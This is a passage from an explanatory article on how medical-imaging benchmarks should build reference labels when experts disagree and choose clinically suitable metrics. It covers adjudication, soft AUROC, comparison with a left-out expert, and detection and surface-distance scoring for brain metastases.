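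STAPLE did much worse than a majority vote on small structures. When the structure filled 5% of the simulated image, STAPLE's outline had a Dice score of 0.28 against the known truth, and the majority vote's had 0.84. At 0.5% of the image, the scores were 0.05 and 0.56. STAPLE's result also depended on the starting values, and 95% of random starts led to a solution that wasn't the best available. The images were synthetic, so results may differ on real scans. Still, benchmarks often focus on small tumours, and He recommends a majority vote for up to ten readers. Organisers who use STAPLE should try several starting points and exclude the voxels on which all readers agree.

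Voting can erase thin structures. If three readers trace the same fine blood vessel one pixel apart, no pixel gets two votes and the vessel disappears from the reference. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski, 2013) gives an extreme example from outside medicine, in which thirteen people marked cracks in an aerial photograph of a landslide and all agreed on only 0.7% of the pixels that anyone had marked. Based on four image collections, one of them retinal, the paper concludes that voting favours obvious features and therefore makes algorithms look better than they are.

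The retinal collection also shows why organisers should check how their rule handles an even number of readers. Two people had traced the blood vessels, and the rule kept every pixel that at least half the readers had marked. One reader is half of two, so the "majority" outline contained everything that either person had drawn.

### Three retina specialists and 1,958 photographs

The best-known comparison of voting with discussion is a Google study, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017; published in *Ophthalmology* in 2018). Three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 retinal photographs from a US screening network for diabetic retinopathy, using a five-point scale from none to proliferative, the most severe. They then discussed every photograph on which they had disagreed, partly online and partly in live sessions, until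 they settled on one grade.

The researchers used the grades given after discussion as the reference for the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade. By this standard, 210 showed moderate or worse disease.

| Readings before discussion | Sensitivity for moderate or worse disease | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% |
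| Majority of the three | 88.1% | 99.4% |

The majority vote was better than any one specialist, but it still missed 25 of the 210 photographs, grading 22 of those 25 as showing no disease. Discussion changed the majority's grade in 113 photographs and made it more severe in 97 of them. This suggests that the specialists had mostly overlooked signs of disease. If they had been guessing at borderline cases, the changes should have gone in both directions about equally often.

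These sensitivities measure agreement with the grades the same people later settled on, not with the patient's actual condition. The specialists also didn't discuss photographs they had already agreed on, so any lesion that all three missed stayed out of the reference.

The choice of reference also affected how much the algorithm appeared to benefit from sharper images. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 when the researchers scored the algorithm against the specialists' majority vote. Against the grades after discussion, the AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. One likely reason is that a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and an early sign of the disease, may fill a single pixel or less in a low-resolution image. If the majority vote had missed many of these, finding them would have lowered the algorithm's score. The researchers had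 also used grades reached after discussion to tune their algorithms, which may have contributed to the difference.

Discussion takes a lot of clinicians' time, but organisers don't need it for every image. Krause and colleagues used it for the test photographs and another 3,737 for tuning the algorithm, but kept the ordinary grades for more than 1.6 million training images.

### Would another panel agree?

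A sceptic could argue that a grade reached by discussion is only one more opinion, because a different panel of three might have agreed on a different grade. If so, the 88.1% measures how well a vote predicts this particular panel's conclusions.

Discussion can correct errors that specialists are able to identify. Dust on a camera lens leaves the same mark on many photographs, and once one specialist notices this, the others can see that the mark isn't a lesion. A specialist who missed a microaneurysm can look again where a colleague points.

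Krause and colleagues provide some evidence of how common such errors are. They also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which the ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the specialists' final grade. The reviewer attributed 69 of these differences (36%) to missed microaneurysms and 39 (20%) to artefacts such as dust. So more than half of the differences look like mistakes that another competent panel would also correct, although this rests on the judgement of one reviewer, who knew which grade the study treated as correct.

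Other disagreements look more like matters of convention, which another panel could reasonably have settled differently. In 30 cases the specialists disagreed about whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which can decide whether the disease counts as mild or moderate. In another 26 they disagreed about the extent of the damage. They found the published definitions unclear in places, so they agreed on more precise ones as they went. They also said that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

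Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested whether different panels agree with each other. Five panels of three retina specialists graded the same 499 photographs. One panel discussed its disagreements in person. The other four used an online tool in which the specialists reviewed disputed photographs in turn, at times that suited them, until they agreed. Two of these four also filled in a form about the individual features they saw.

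The researchers compared each remote panel with the one that met in person, using a weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of the difference between the two grades. The panels without the form scored 0.948 and 0.943, and those with it scored 0.921 and 0.963. The form helped panels agree in fewer rounds, perhaps because "is this a haemorrhage?" is easier to settle than "is this moderate?". Organisers can therefore use specialists in different cities without losing much consistency.

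These figures are evidence that the result doesn't depend mainly on who is on the panel. But they don't settle the matter, because panels can have a high weighted kappa and still differ in ways that matter to patients. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the vote and the discussion had a weighted kappa of 0.91, yet the vote missed 12% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease. The two studies used different photographs, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but two panels with a kappa of 0.94 could still disagree about a fair number of patients who need treatment. All five panels also consisted of retina specialists, who may share habits that discussion among them wouldn't reveal.

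For a test set, discussion after independent readings is usually worth the effort, because the reference can then include findings that a vote would discard. Organisers should also keep the original readings for soft labels, and they should let a panel call a case indeterminate instead of forcing it to agree. To measure how much the results depend on the choice of panel, they could ask a second panel, ideally from hospitals with different training, to independently grade and discuss a random sample of perhaps 200 cases. They could then report how often the two panels disagreed about treatment, and whether the leading algorithm would still have come first under the second panel's reference.

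## Scoring algorithms on cases where experts disagree

Organisers still have to score algorithms on cases that experts can't settle by discussion. Suppose two radiologists see a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray and a third doesn't. The third may have missed a faint line that anyone would accept once a colleague pointed it out. Or the line could just as well be a fold of skin, and nobody can tell which from the film. A majority vote labels the film "positive" either way. That label is fair to the algorithms if the third radiologist made a mistake, but if the film is ambiguous, scoring against it rewards algorithms for a certainty that no radiologist could justify.

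### Reader error and ambiguous images

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which comes from unreliable readings, from inherent uncertainty, which remains because the image contains too little information. More readers, better training and clearer instructions reduce annotation uncertainty, but they don't reduce inherent uncertainty, and neither does adjudication by discussion.

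A two-to-one split among experts doesn't show why they disagreed, so someone has to re-examine the cases. Stutz and colleagues had two dermatologists review some of the least certain cases in a collection of skin photographs. The dermatologists attributed most of the disagreements to missing information or inconclusive photographs, and only a few to mistakes. This was a small, informal exercise, but its result differs from that of the Google study of retinal photographs, where a reviewer attributed more than half of the differences to missed lesions and artefacts. One likely reason is that two skin diseases can look identical in a photograph, whereas in a clinic a dermatologist would ask questions or take a biopsy.

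Every neural network in the study by Cino and colleagues misclassified certain skin images, and the problem also seems to lie in the images themselves. The six dermatologists agreed with one another less on those images (kappa 0.275) than on the control images (kappa 0.456). Such experienced readers shouldn't make careless mistakes often enough to explain agreement that low.

Organisers can roughly estimate how many disagreements in their own task are oversights by showing readers a sample of disputed cases with their colleagues' marks. Disagreements that readers resolve immediately were probably oversights.

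### Scoring against a range of possible answers

The algorithms that Stutz and colleagues tested choose among 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists reviewed each case and listed the possible conditions, from most to least likely. Under the usual method, a condition gets 1 point for each list that ranks it first, 1/2 for second place and 1/3 for third, and tied conditions share the points. The condition with the most points counts as the correct answer, even if its lead is small.

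Stutz and colleagues instead use the dermatologists' lists to generate 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for each case. One set might give haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels) a probability of 40% and melanoma 30%, and another might give the reverse. Annotation uncertainty appears as differences between the sets, and inherent uncertainty appears within a set when no condition is clearly the most likely. The researchers score the algorithm against the most likely condition in each set and average the results.

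Stutz and colleagues describe a case in which six dermatologists' ranked lists add up to 2.83 points for haemangioma and 2.33 for melanoma. They generated the probability of each condition with two statistical models, one based on the rankings themselves and one on the points. Each algorithm could suggest three conditions and was marked correct if the right one was among them.

| Algorithm | Its three suggestions | Usual score | Score with the ranking model | Score with the points model |
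|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Atypical nevus, haemangioma, melanocytic nevus | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| B | Haemangioma, melanocytic nevus, melanoma | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The usual method gives both algorithms the same score because both suggested haemangioma. But melanoma ranked first in 30% of the sets from the ranking model, and only algorithm B suggested it.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that the usual method severely overstated performance across the whole dataset. They plot the overstatement for a range of assumptions about the dermatologists' reliability instead of giving one figure, and it grows as the assumed reliability falls. One algorithm's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst of the 1,000 sets, but that range doesn't measure the overstatement. For at least a quarter of the cases, the leading condition often changed from one set to another. The ranking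 of the four algorithms also changed when they had to name the two or three most likely conditions exactly.

This method needs a value for the readers' reliability, and nobody knows the right one, so the organiser should publish results for several. The method also handles annotation uncertainty better than inherent uncertainty. If 1,000 dermatologists split 60 to 40 between haemangioma and melanoma, haemangioma will lead in practically every set, and the method will treat it as the certain answer even though the photograph is still ambiguous. Requiring the algorithm to name both conditions avoids this.

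### Soft labels and soft AUROC

A simpler option is to keep the votes. A soft label records the share of readers who chose each answer, so the disputed chest X-ray gets the label 2/3 positive. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, give a version of the AUROC that works with these shares. With p for the share of readers who called a case positive,

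soft AUROC = (sum of p_j × (1 − p_i) over all pairs where the algorithm ranks case j above case i) / (P × N)

where P is the sum of p over all cases and N is the sum of 1 − p. Each product is the probability that case j is positive and case i negative, if someone drew each label at random from its readers' votes. An algorithm therefore earns most for ranking a unanimous positive above a unanimous negative, and less for pairs where the readers had doubts.

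In an example with four cases, the positive shares are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. One algorithm ranks the cases in that order, and another swaps the first two. By majority vote, the first two cases are positive and the last two are negative, so both algorithms have an ordinary AUROC of 1. P and N are both 2, so the denominator is 4.

| Pair of cases | Ranked in order of shares | First two swapped |
|---|---|---|
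| 1 and 2/3 | 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 | 2/3 × 0 = 0 |
| 1 and 1/3 | 1 × 2/3 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 × 1 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2/3 and 0 | 2/3 × 1 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/3 and 0 | 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 3.44 | 3.11 |
| Soft AUROC | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The second algorithm loses marks because it was more confident about a disputed case than about one on which every reader agreed.

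Lionetti and colleagues write the formula on two lines that differ slightly. The second line gives the values above. The first also pairs each case with itself, which adds p × (1 − p) for every case and raises the scores to 0.97 and 0.89. This can't change a ranking, because every algorithm gains the same amount on the same cases, but organisers should state which version they used. Under either version, even the best possible order scores less than 1. A benchmark with more disagreement has a lower maximum, so soft scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable.

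To see whether this affects real rankings, Lionetti and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of four pretrained neural networks and scored them on 13 tasks from three collections of medical images. The top-ranked network changed on four tasks, each time to VGG-16, the oldest of the networks.

| Task | Leader on ordinary AUROC | Ordinary AUROC (leader, VGG-16) | Soft AUROC (former leader, VGG-16) |
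|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of skin lesions (ENHANCE) | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.709, 0.694 | 0.558, 0.560 |
| Pneumothorax (VinDr) | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.958, 0.928 | 0.903, 0.924 |
| Enlarged heart (CheXpert) | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.752, 0.717 | 0.683, 0.694 |
| Atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue (CheXpert) | ResNet-50 | 0.765, 0.742 | 0.729, 0.735 |

Lionetti and colleagues also give lung fibrosis and thickening of the lung's lining as examples where the winner changed, but VGG-16 already led on both. The ordinary and soft scores were least alike for pneumothorax, with an R² of 0.465 across the four networks. Recalculating this value from the published scores confirms that it belongs to VinDr, as in the paper's results table, and not to CheXpert, as in its text.

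Most of these changes are between networks that already had similar scores. The same was true when Lionetti and colleagues rescored ten algorithms from the CheXpert leaderboard. For an enlarged heart, the leader dropped to sixth and the fourth algorithm rose to first, but all ten were within 0.02 of one another on both metrics. A better argument for soft scoring is that it makes the ranking depend less on which readers took part. When Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly resampled the readers' votes, soft scoring gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary scoring on three of nine tasks for AUROC and on eight of nine for average precision, a related metric.

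Soft labels work less well when readers disagree because one of them made a mistake. If two radiologists report a pneumothorax and a third overlooks it, the label is 2/3 even though all three would agree after a second look, and an algorithm is penalized for scoring the film as high as the obvious cases. A fraction based on three readers is also a crude estimate, since another three might have been unanimous.

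### The score an expert could expect

Organisers often compare an algorithm's score with a doctor's, but the doctor's score depends on how much the readers who set the reference disagreed. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple biased-coin model. If a reader agrees with the majority of similar readers with probability p, the reader's expected accuracy against the majority label is p.

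Disputed cases do little to separate an expert from someone who is guessing. Suppose that five radiologists split three to two on each of 100 X-rays, so the probability p that a radiologist gives the majority answer is about 0.6. A sixth, equally skilled radiologist can expect to score 60%, and has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching 80%. Someone flipping a coin can expect 50%. When p is 0.9, the sixth radiologist can expect 90%, and the coin flipper still 50%.

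Elangovan and colleagues also work out the expected F1 score, which applies the Dice formula to whole cases: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). If m is the share of cases that the majority called positive,

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

When p is 0.9, the expected F1 is 0.90 if half the cases are positive but 0.64 if a tenth are. A low F1 can therefore result from the finding being rare, even if the readers mostly agree.

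The test of the model used 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray for the reference, and three others had read the X-rays separately. Where all five agreed, the other three had a mean accuracy of 0.95. Where the five split three to two, it was 0.63, close to the predicted 0.6. The mean F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.55, but this exaggerates the drop, because the 0.89 leaves out four findings that were positive in fewer than a tenth of the unanimous X-rays. Including them lowers the 0.89 to 0.71.

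Elangovan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose AI models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Preview, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to current AI, but they show how the method works. The results below are for Gemini 3 Preview on two of the findings. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Readers who agreed | X-rays | Accuracy (AI, radiologists) | F1 (AI, radiologists) |
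|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.63, 0.66 | 0.67, 0.64 |
| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.35, 0.70 |
| | All films | 500 | 0.75, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.68 |
| Support devices | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.62, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.72 |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.86, 0.93 |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.72, 0.98 | 0.76, 0.98 |
| | All films | 500 | 0.72, 0.93 | 0.78, 0.93 |

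For support devices, the AI was 5 percentage points less accurate than the radiologists on the most disputed films and 26 points less accurate on the unanimous ones. This is good evidence that scoring an algorithm on disputed cases can hide how weak it is.

The result for an enlarged heart is less convincing, although Elangovan and colleagues use it as an example of a weakness that the overall score hides. The F1 scores are almost equal overall (0.66 and 0.68) and very different on the unanimous films (0.35 and 0.70). But only six of those 162 films were positive, so a few errors could account for the difference. Overall accuracy hid very little of the gap, since the AI trailed by 6 points overall and by 7 on the unanimous films.

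Disagreement among readers can also mislead someone comparing two algorithms. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared slightly better than Gemini 3 Preview on the films where the readers split three to two, but it was worse on the films where they were unanimous.

Soft labels can escape this problem when a benchmark mixes clear and disputed cases, as real benchmarks do. In the example with four cases, the disputed ones helped to separate the two algorithms because soft AUROC compared them with the clear ones. Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft labels don't escape the problem, but they derived their result for accuracy and F1 against a majority label, and it doesn't carry over to a soft metric on mixed cases. They would be right if every film in a benchmark had a positive share of 0.6, because every ranking would then get the same soft AUROC and the benchmark could not distinguish any two algorithms.

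### Twenty-three indeterminate knees

Organisers sometimes have to decide what to do with a category for doubtful cases. On the Kellgren–Lawrence scale for knee arthritis, grade 0 is normal, grade 1 is doubtful, and grades 2 to 4 count as arthritis. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, show how much can depend on grade 1.

Researchers asked 51 Hungarian school students whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. Every student judged the images once with an AI assistant and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers had chosen the images so that the assistant was right on 35 of the 50. The images came from a public collection whose labels put 25 at grade 0 and 25 at grade 2 or above. By those labels, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

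A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images without seeing the old labels, and assigned grade 1 to 23 of them. Baltay and colleagues tried three ways of handling these images. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a correct answer with the assistant divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no benefit.

| Labels | Images scored | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
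| Original labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| New labels, indeterminate images left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| New labels, indeterminate images count as normal | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| New labels, indeterminate images count as arthritis | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The benefit is no longer statistically significant under any of the three. On the same 27 images, the original labels also gave a benefit that wasn't significant (odds ratio 1.14), so leaving out the doubtful images mattered more than relabelling the rest. The study doesn't establish that the old labels were wrong and had made the assistant look useful. An odds ratio of 1.16 is only slightly below 1.23, and a study is less likely to detect an effect with 27 images than with 50. Two secondary analyses of the 27 images still found a small benefit (p = 0.037 and 0.046).

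The other two rows are better evidence because they keep all 50 images and change only the labels. They suggest that much of the original benefit came from the doubtful images. On those 23 images, seeing the assistant's answer turned 116 wrong answers into right ones and 26 right answers into wrong ones, according to the original labels. The assistant was trained on labels from the same collection, so it may have taught the students to label borderline knees the way they are usually labeled there.

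The new labels are also weak. The three readers had a kappa of only 0.18 on the full scale and 0.38 on whether arthritis was present. They graded higher on average than the original readers, and sometimes gave different final grades to images on which their separate ratings had been identical. Of the 27 remaining images, 21 showed arthritis, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, almost as high as the students scored without the assistant. School students may also respond to an AI's advice quite differently from doctors.

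The way indeterminate images were scored also affected which kind of mistake the students seemed to make. Baltay and colleagues counted how often students accepted wrong advice from the assistant. When the indeterminate images were left out, every such error was a case of arthritis that the assistant had missed. When they were counted as normal, 247 of the 354 errors were false alarms. The students' answers were the same in both analyses, so a paper that reported only one analysis could have recommended the wrong kind of training.

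### Comparison with a left-out expert

When experts disagree a lot, a low score may be the best that any reader or algorithm could achieve. Benchmark designers can check this by leaving out each reader in turn and scoring both that reader and the algorithm against a reference made from the remaining readers.

*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared AI models with dermatologists on 78 cases from SCIN, a public collection of skin photographs that patients took themselves. Three dermatologists had each listed up to three diagnoses per case. Leaving out each dermatologist in turn gave 234 comparisons, and the AI could offer only as many diagnoses as the dermatologist it was compared with. Of the three cheap or mid-priced models tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview did best, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6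 and GPT-4o-mini.

| What counted as agreement | Left-out dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% |
| First diagnosis is on either colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| First diagnosis matches the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% |

A score of 29.1% would look terrible on its own, but next to the dermatologists' column, the AI appears to match a specialist on the two strictest measures. The coin-flip argument applies here too, though. Dermatologists themselves mostly fail the strict measures, which leaves little room for a good diagnostician to stand out. On the last measure, the AI's lead amounts to a single comparison out of 234. The AI was behind the dermatologists on the looser measures, which leave more room for skill to show.

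The 78 cases were also harder than usual. The public release of SCIN merges the three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list without identifying who gave each one. Dolphin and Knowles had to infer this from the order of the confidence ratings, which worked for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. In those cases, the dermatologists tended to list more conditions and feel less sure. If the release had included a code for each dermatologist, Dolphin and Knowles could have used all 318.

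Even with perfect data, comparing an algorithm with expert readings can only show that it agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another.

### Choosing among the methods

Leaving out disputed cases is the simplest method, and it is reasonable for a benchmark that claims to test only clear ones. But it changes the mix of patients. In the knee study, the share of images with arthritis rose from 50% under the original labels to 78% among the images that remained. Leaving out disputed cases can also remove the patients for whom doctors most want help, such as those with thin melanomas, which pathologists often disagree about.

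Organisers who leave cases out should check whether those cases could have changed the winner. Suppose algorithm A gets five more clear cases right than algorithm B, and they give different answers on eight of the excluded cases. If B were right on all eight, it would win by three, so A's victory depends on the unknown labels. If they differed on only four, A would win whatever the labels were. The knee study counted every excluded case as positive and then every one as negative, which is a weaker check because the true labels are probably a mixture.

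Reporting results separately for each level of agreement is a better default for most benchmarks. It keeps every case, needs no statistical model, and shows whether an algorithm fails on clear cases or only on those that divide experts. Each group has to be large enough, though, and the six positive films in the CheXpert test were too few. Organisers also shouldn't rank algorithms on the unanimous cases alone, since those are often the easiest.

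A challenge usually needs one number to rank its entries, and soft AUROC can serve if most of the disagreement comes from ambiguous images. If most of it comes from mistakes, the organisers should first pay for the readers to discuss the cases. Any benchmark that claims an algorithm performs "at expert level" should also compare it with a left-out expert, because soft AUROC alone doesn't show how the algorithm compares with an expert.

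Combining these methods takes little extra work because they all start from the individual readings. Organisers should therefore publish each reader's answers under an anonymous code, unless privacy rules prevent it.

### When the treatment decision is yes or no

A surgeon could object that soft labels don't show whether removing a mole was right, and that the benchmark should record this because surgeons must either remove a mole or leave it.

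The objection is right that the decision is yes or no, but the label doesn't have to be. Suppose that missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor should then take a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1/11, or about 9%. A majority label discards the information needed to estimate that probability. For the patient whose photograph divided the six dermatologists, a majority label of "haemangioma" would count a biopsy as a mistake, even though several of them had listed melanoma as a possibility.

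However, the share of readers who chose an answer isn't the probability of disease. If two of six dermatologists suspect melanoma, the patient's risk could be 5% or 60%, depending on how good they are at spotting it. Organisers who want to use shares as probabilities should check them against biopsies, for example by taking the lesions that a third of readers called melanoma and counting how many were.

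One useful simplification is to label the decision instead of the diagnosis. Dermatologists who disagree about whether a spot is a haemangioma or a skin tag may still agree that it doesn't need to be removed. Stutz and colleagues tried something similar by sorting 419 skin conditions into low, medium and high risk. The labels became more certain on average, but many cases still had evidence for more than one level of risk. This makes accuracy on high-risk cases hard to define, because it isn't clear which cases are high-risk.

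When readers can't agree even on what to do, a benchmark could accept "get another test" as a correct answer. Doctors who aren't sure often order one anyway. The organisers would need to limit how often an algorithm can give this answer, because otherwise it could avoid ever being wrong by always asking for another test.

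## Choosing metrics that match clinical use

After settling the reference standard, organisers have to decide how to compare an algorithm's output with it. Metrics Reloaded, a framework by Maier-Hein and colleagues for choosing metrics, addresses three common mistakes: treating the task as the wrong kind of problem, choosing a metric that works poorly on the data, and applying a suitable metric in a way that distorts the result.

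Suppose a hospital wants software for patients whose cancer has spread to the brain. Doctors often treat these metastases with radiosurgery, which aims a high dose of radiation at each one. They have to find every metastasis, and they need an outline of each to plan the dose. One patient may have a single metastasis 3 cm across, and another may have a dozen, some only 3 mm across.

### Choosing the problem category

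The framework covers four categories of problem, and the same brain scan could be used for any of them.

| Category | Question about the scan |
|---|---|
| Image-level classification | Does it show any metastases? |
| Semantic segmentation | Which voxels are tumour? |
| Object detection | Where is each metastasis? |
| Instance segmentation | Where is each metastasis, and what is its outline? |

Many engineers would choose semantic segmentation and score it with Dice. Take a patient with one metastasis of 1,000 voxels and four of 10 voxels each. An algorithm outlines the large one perfectly and misses the rest:

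Dice = 2 × 1,000 / (1,040 + 1,000) = 0.98

It has found one metastasis in five, and the other four could go untreated.

Semantic segmentation can also hide boundary errors when two metastases lie close together. If the predicted outline of one extends to the edge of its neighbour, the distance to the nearest reference boundary there is zero, so a boundary metric counts no error. In instance segmentation, the organisers first pair each predicted metastasis with one in the reference, then compare only the boundaries of that pair.

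Radiosurgery therefore calls for instance segmentation. However, the framework recommends object detection if a substantial share of the objects is small, because overlap is unreliable for small ones. Maier-Hein and colleagues advise choosing metrics separately for each clinical question, so the organisers could treat detection and outlining as separate questions. They could score detection for all metastases, and outlines only for those at least 5 mm across. The clinicians who plan the treatment should set the cut-off.

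### Filling in the problem fingerprint

The problem fingerprint is a list of properties of the task, each with a yes-or-no answer or a few options. The properties fall into five groups: the problem category, the clinical interest, the structures in the image, the dataset, and the algorithm's output. Part of the fingerprint for brain metastases might look like this:

| Question | Answer | Consequence |
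|---|---|---|
| Does the exact boundary matter? | Yes, it guides the radiation | Add a boundary metric to the overlap metric |
| Are the structures small compared with the voxels? | Some are | Use a lenient rule for matching them |
| Do their sizes vary widely? | Yes | Report results by size |
| Do readers draw the boundary differently? | Yes | Use a boundary metric with a tolerance |
| Is a miss worse than a false alarm? | Yes | Give misses more weight |
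| Does the algorithm give a confidence score for each object? | Yes | Also use a metric that covers many thresholds |
| Can a scan contain no metastases? | Yes | Fix a rule for empty scans |

Clinicians can answer most of these questions without knowing any formulas, and engineers can understand what the answers imply without knowing much about brain cancer. The answers depend on how doctors will use the output. Cell tracking and radiotherapy planning may use the same neural network, but tracking mainly needs the centre of each cell, while radiotherapy needs exact edges.

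The design of the algorithm shouldn't affect the choice of metric. Many teams train segmentation networks to maximise a version of Dice, and some then report Dice because it matches the training. Maier-Hein and colleagues instead recommend choosing the metric based on the clinical problem and letting teams adapt their training to it.

The framework's yes-or-no questions don't always have a clear answer. If only some of the targets are small, for example, two neurosurgeons might answer a question about size differently. The framework suggests following both branches when in doubt, but this can produce too many metrics. Organisers should publish the completed fingerprint with the benchmark so that readers who disagree with a metric can see which answer led to it.

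### Matching small lesions

A common rule counts a metastasis as found if the intersection over union is above 0.5. This is much stricter for small objects than for large ones, as shifting a square outline sideways by one pixel shows:

| | 3-by-3-pixel lesion | 30-by-30-pixel lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the lesion | 9 | 900 |
| Pixels shared after the shift | 6 | 870 |
| Dice | 0.67 | 0.97 |
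| Intersection over union | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The error is one pixel in both cases, and it may come from the reader who drew the reference. The common rule requires a score above 0.5, so the small lesion, at 0.50, isn't a match. The algorithm gets a miss for the reference lesion and a false positive for its own outline, even though a doctor who looked at that outline would have seen the metastasis.

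Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for small structures, so the organisers of the brain benchmark might accept an intersection over union of 0.1. They could instead use intersection over reference, the share of the reference lesion that the prediction covers. That measure needs care, because an outline covering half the brain would get a perfect score for every metastasis in it.

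Organisers next need a rule for ambiguous matches, because an algorithm may mark the same metastasis twice or draw one outline around two neighbours. If the algorithm gives confidence scores, the framework's default is to match predictions to reference lesions in order of confidence, starting with the highest. Organisers can then count a second mark on the same metastasis as a false positive, which makes sense for radiosurgery because a planner would have to delete the duplicate.

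### Counting hits and false alarms

Specificity and the AUROC don't work for detection, because there are no true negatives to count. Organisers can use the F-score instead, with a parameter β that sets the weight of misses:

F_β = (1 + β²) TP / ((1 + β²) TP + β² FN + FP)

The Fβ score weights misses and false positives equally when β = 1, and gives a miss four times the weight of a false positive when β = 2. Suppose the test scans contain 100 metastases. Algorithm A finds 92 with 60 false positives, and algorithm B finds 80 with 10 false positives.

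| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| F₂ | 0.83 | 0.82 |

B scores clearly higher on F₁ and slightly lower on F₂. The clinicians have to decide whether finding 12 more metastases is worth 50 more false marks, and they should decide before seeing which team benefits.

Both scores use a single confidence threshold, which may suit one algorithm better than another. The organisers should make sure it is set using cases outside the test set. The framework also recommends adding a metric that covers many thresholds, such as the free-response ROC (FROC) score, which averages the sensitivity at several rates of false positives per scan. Some well-known benchmarks use rates of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8. If a doctor would switch off software that marked eight false metastases per scan, performance at that rate shouldn't affect the ranking. Organisers can choose a narrower range, but the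 scores then won't be comparable with those of other benchmarks.

The FROC score also depends on how many healthy scans the test set includes. An algorithm with 100 false positives in 50 scans averages two per scan. If the organisers add 50 healthy scans on which it marks nothing, the average falls to one and the FROC score rises. Average precision, the usual alternative, doesn't change when these scans are added, as long as the organisers pool the detections from all scans before computing it.

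### Surface distance and its tolerance

For each metastasis the algorithm has found, the organisers can now score the outline. The framework's usual choice is an overlap metric such as Dice together with a boundary metric. If readers differ on where the edge is, it recommends the normalized surface distance (NSD), also called surface Dice. This is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a tolerance τ of the other surface:

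NSD = (part of A's surface within τ of B + part of B's surface within τ of A) / (A's surface + B's surface)

For example, suppose a reference surface has 600 points and a predicted surface has 580. If 540 of the reference points and 530 of the predicted points lie within the 1 mm tolerance of the other surface, the NSD is 1,070/1,180, or 0.91. A higher value is better, despite the metric's name. A 30 mm spike lowers the NSD no more than a 3 mm spike with the same surface area, so organisers who care how far an outline strays should also use a Hausdorff distance.

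Clinicians can set the tolerance by measuring their own disagreement. Several of them independently outline the same metastases, then measure the distances between the surfaces. If 95% of those distances are below 1 mm, then 1 mm is a reasonable starting point, because the reference can't reliably distinguish smaller errors from differences between clinicians. Maier-Hein and colleagues allow a rule of thumb if nobody has measured the disagreement.

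However, a difference between readers isn't necessarily harmless to the patient. If readers differ by up to 2 mm and the organisers adopt that as the tolerance, an algorithm could outline a round metastasis 4 mm across as a ball 8 mm across, 2 mm too large on every side, and still get a perfect NSD of 1. The outline would have eight times the volume of the tumour, so most of it would be healthy brain. Dice would be 0.22. The people who plan the radiation should therefore set an upper limit on the tolerance. This is also a good reason to keep Dice for the larger metastases, where it works well.

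### Averaging without hiding the misses

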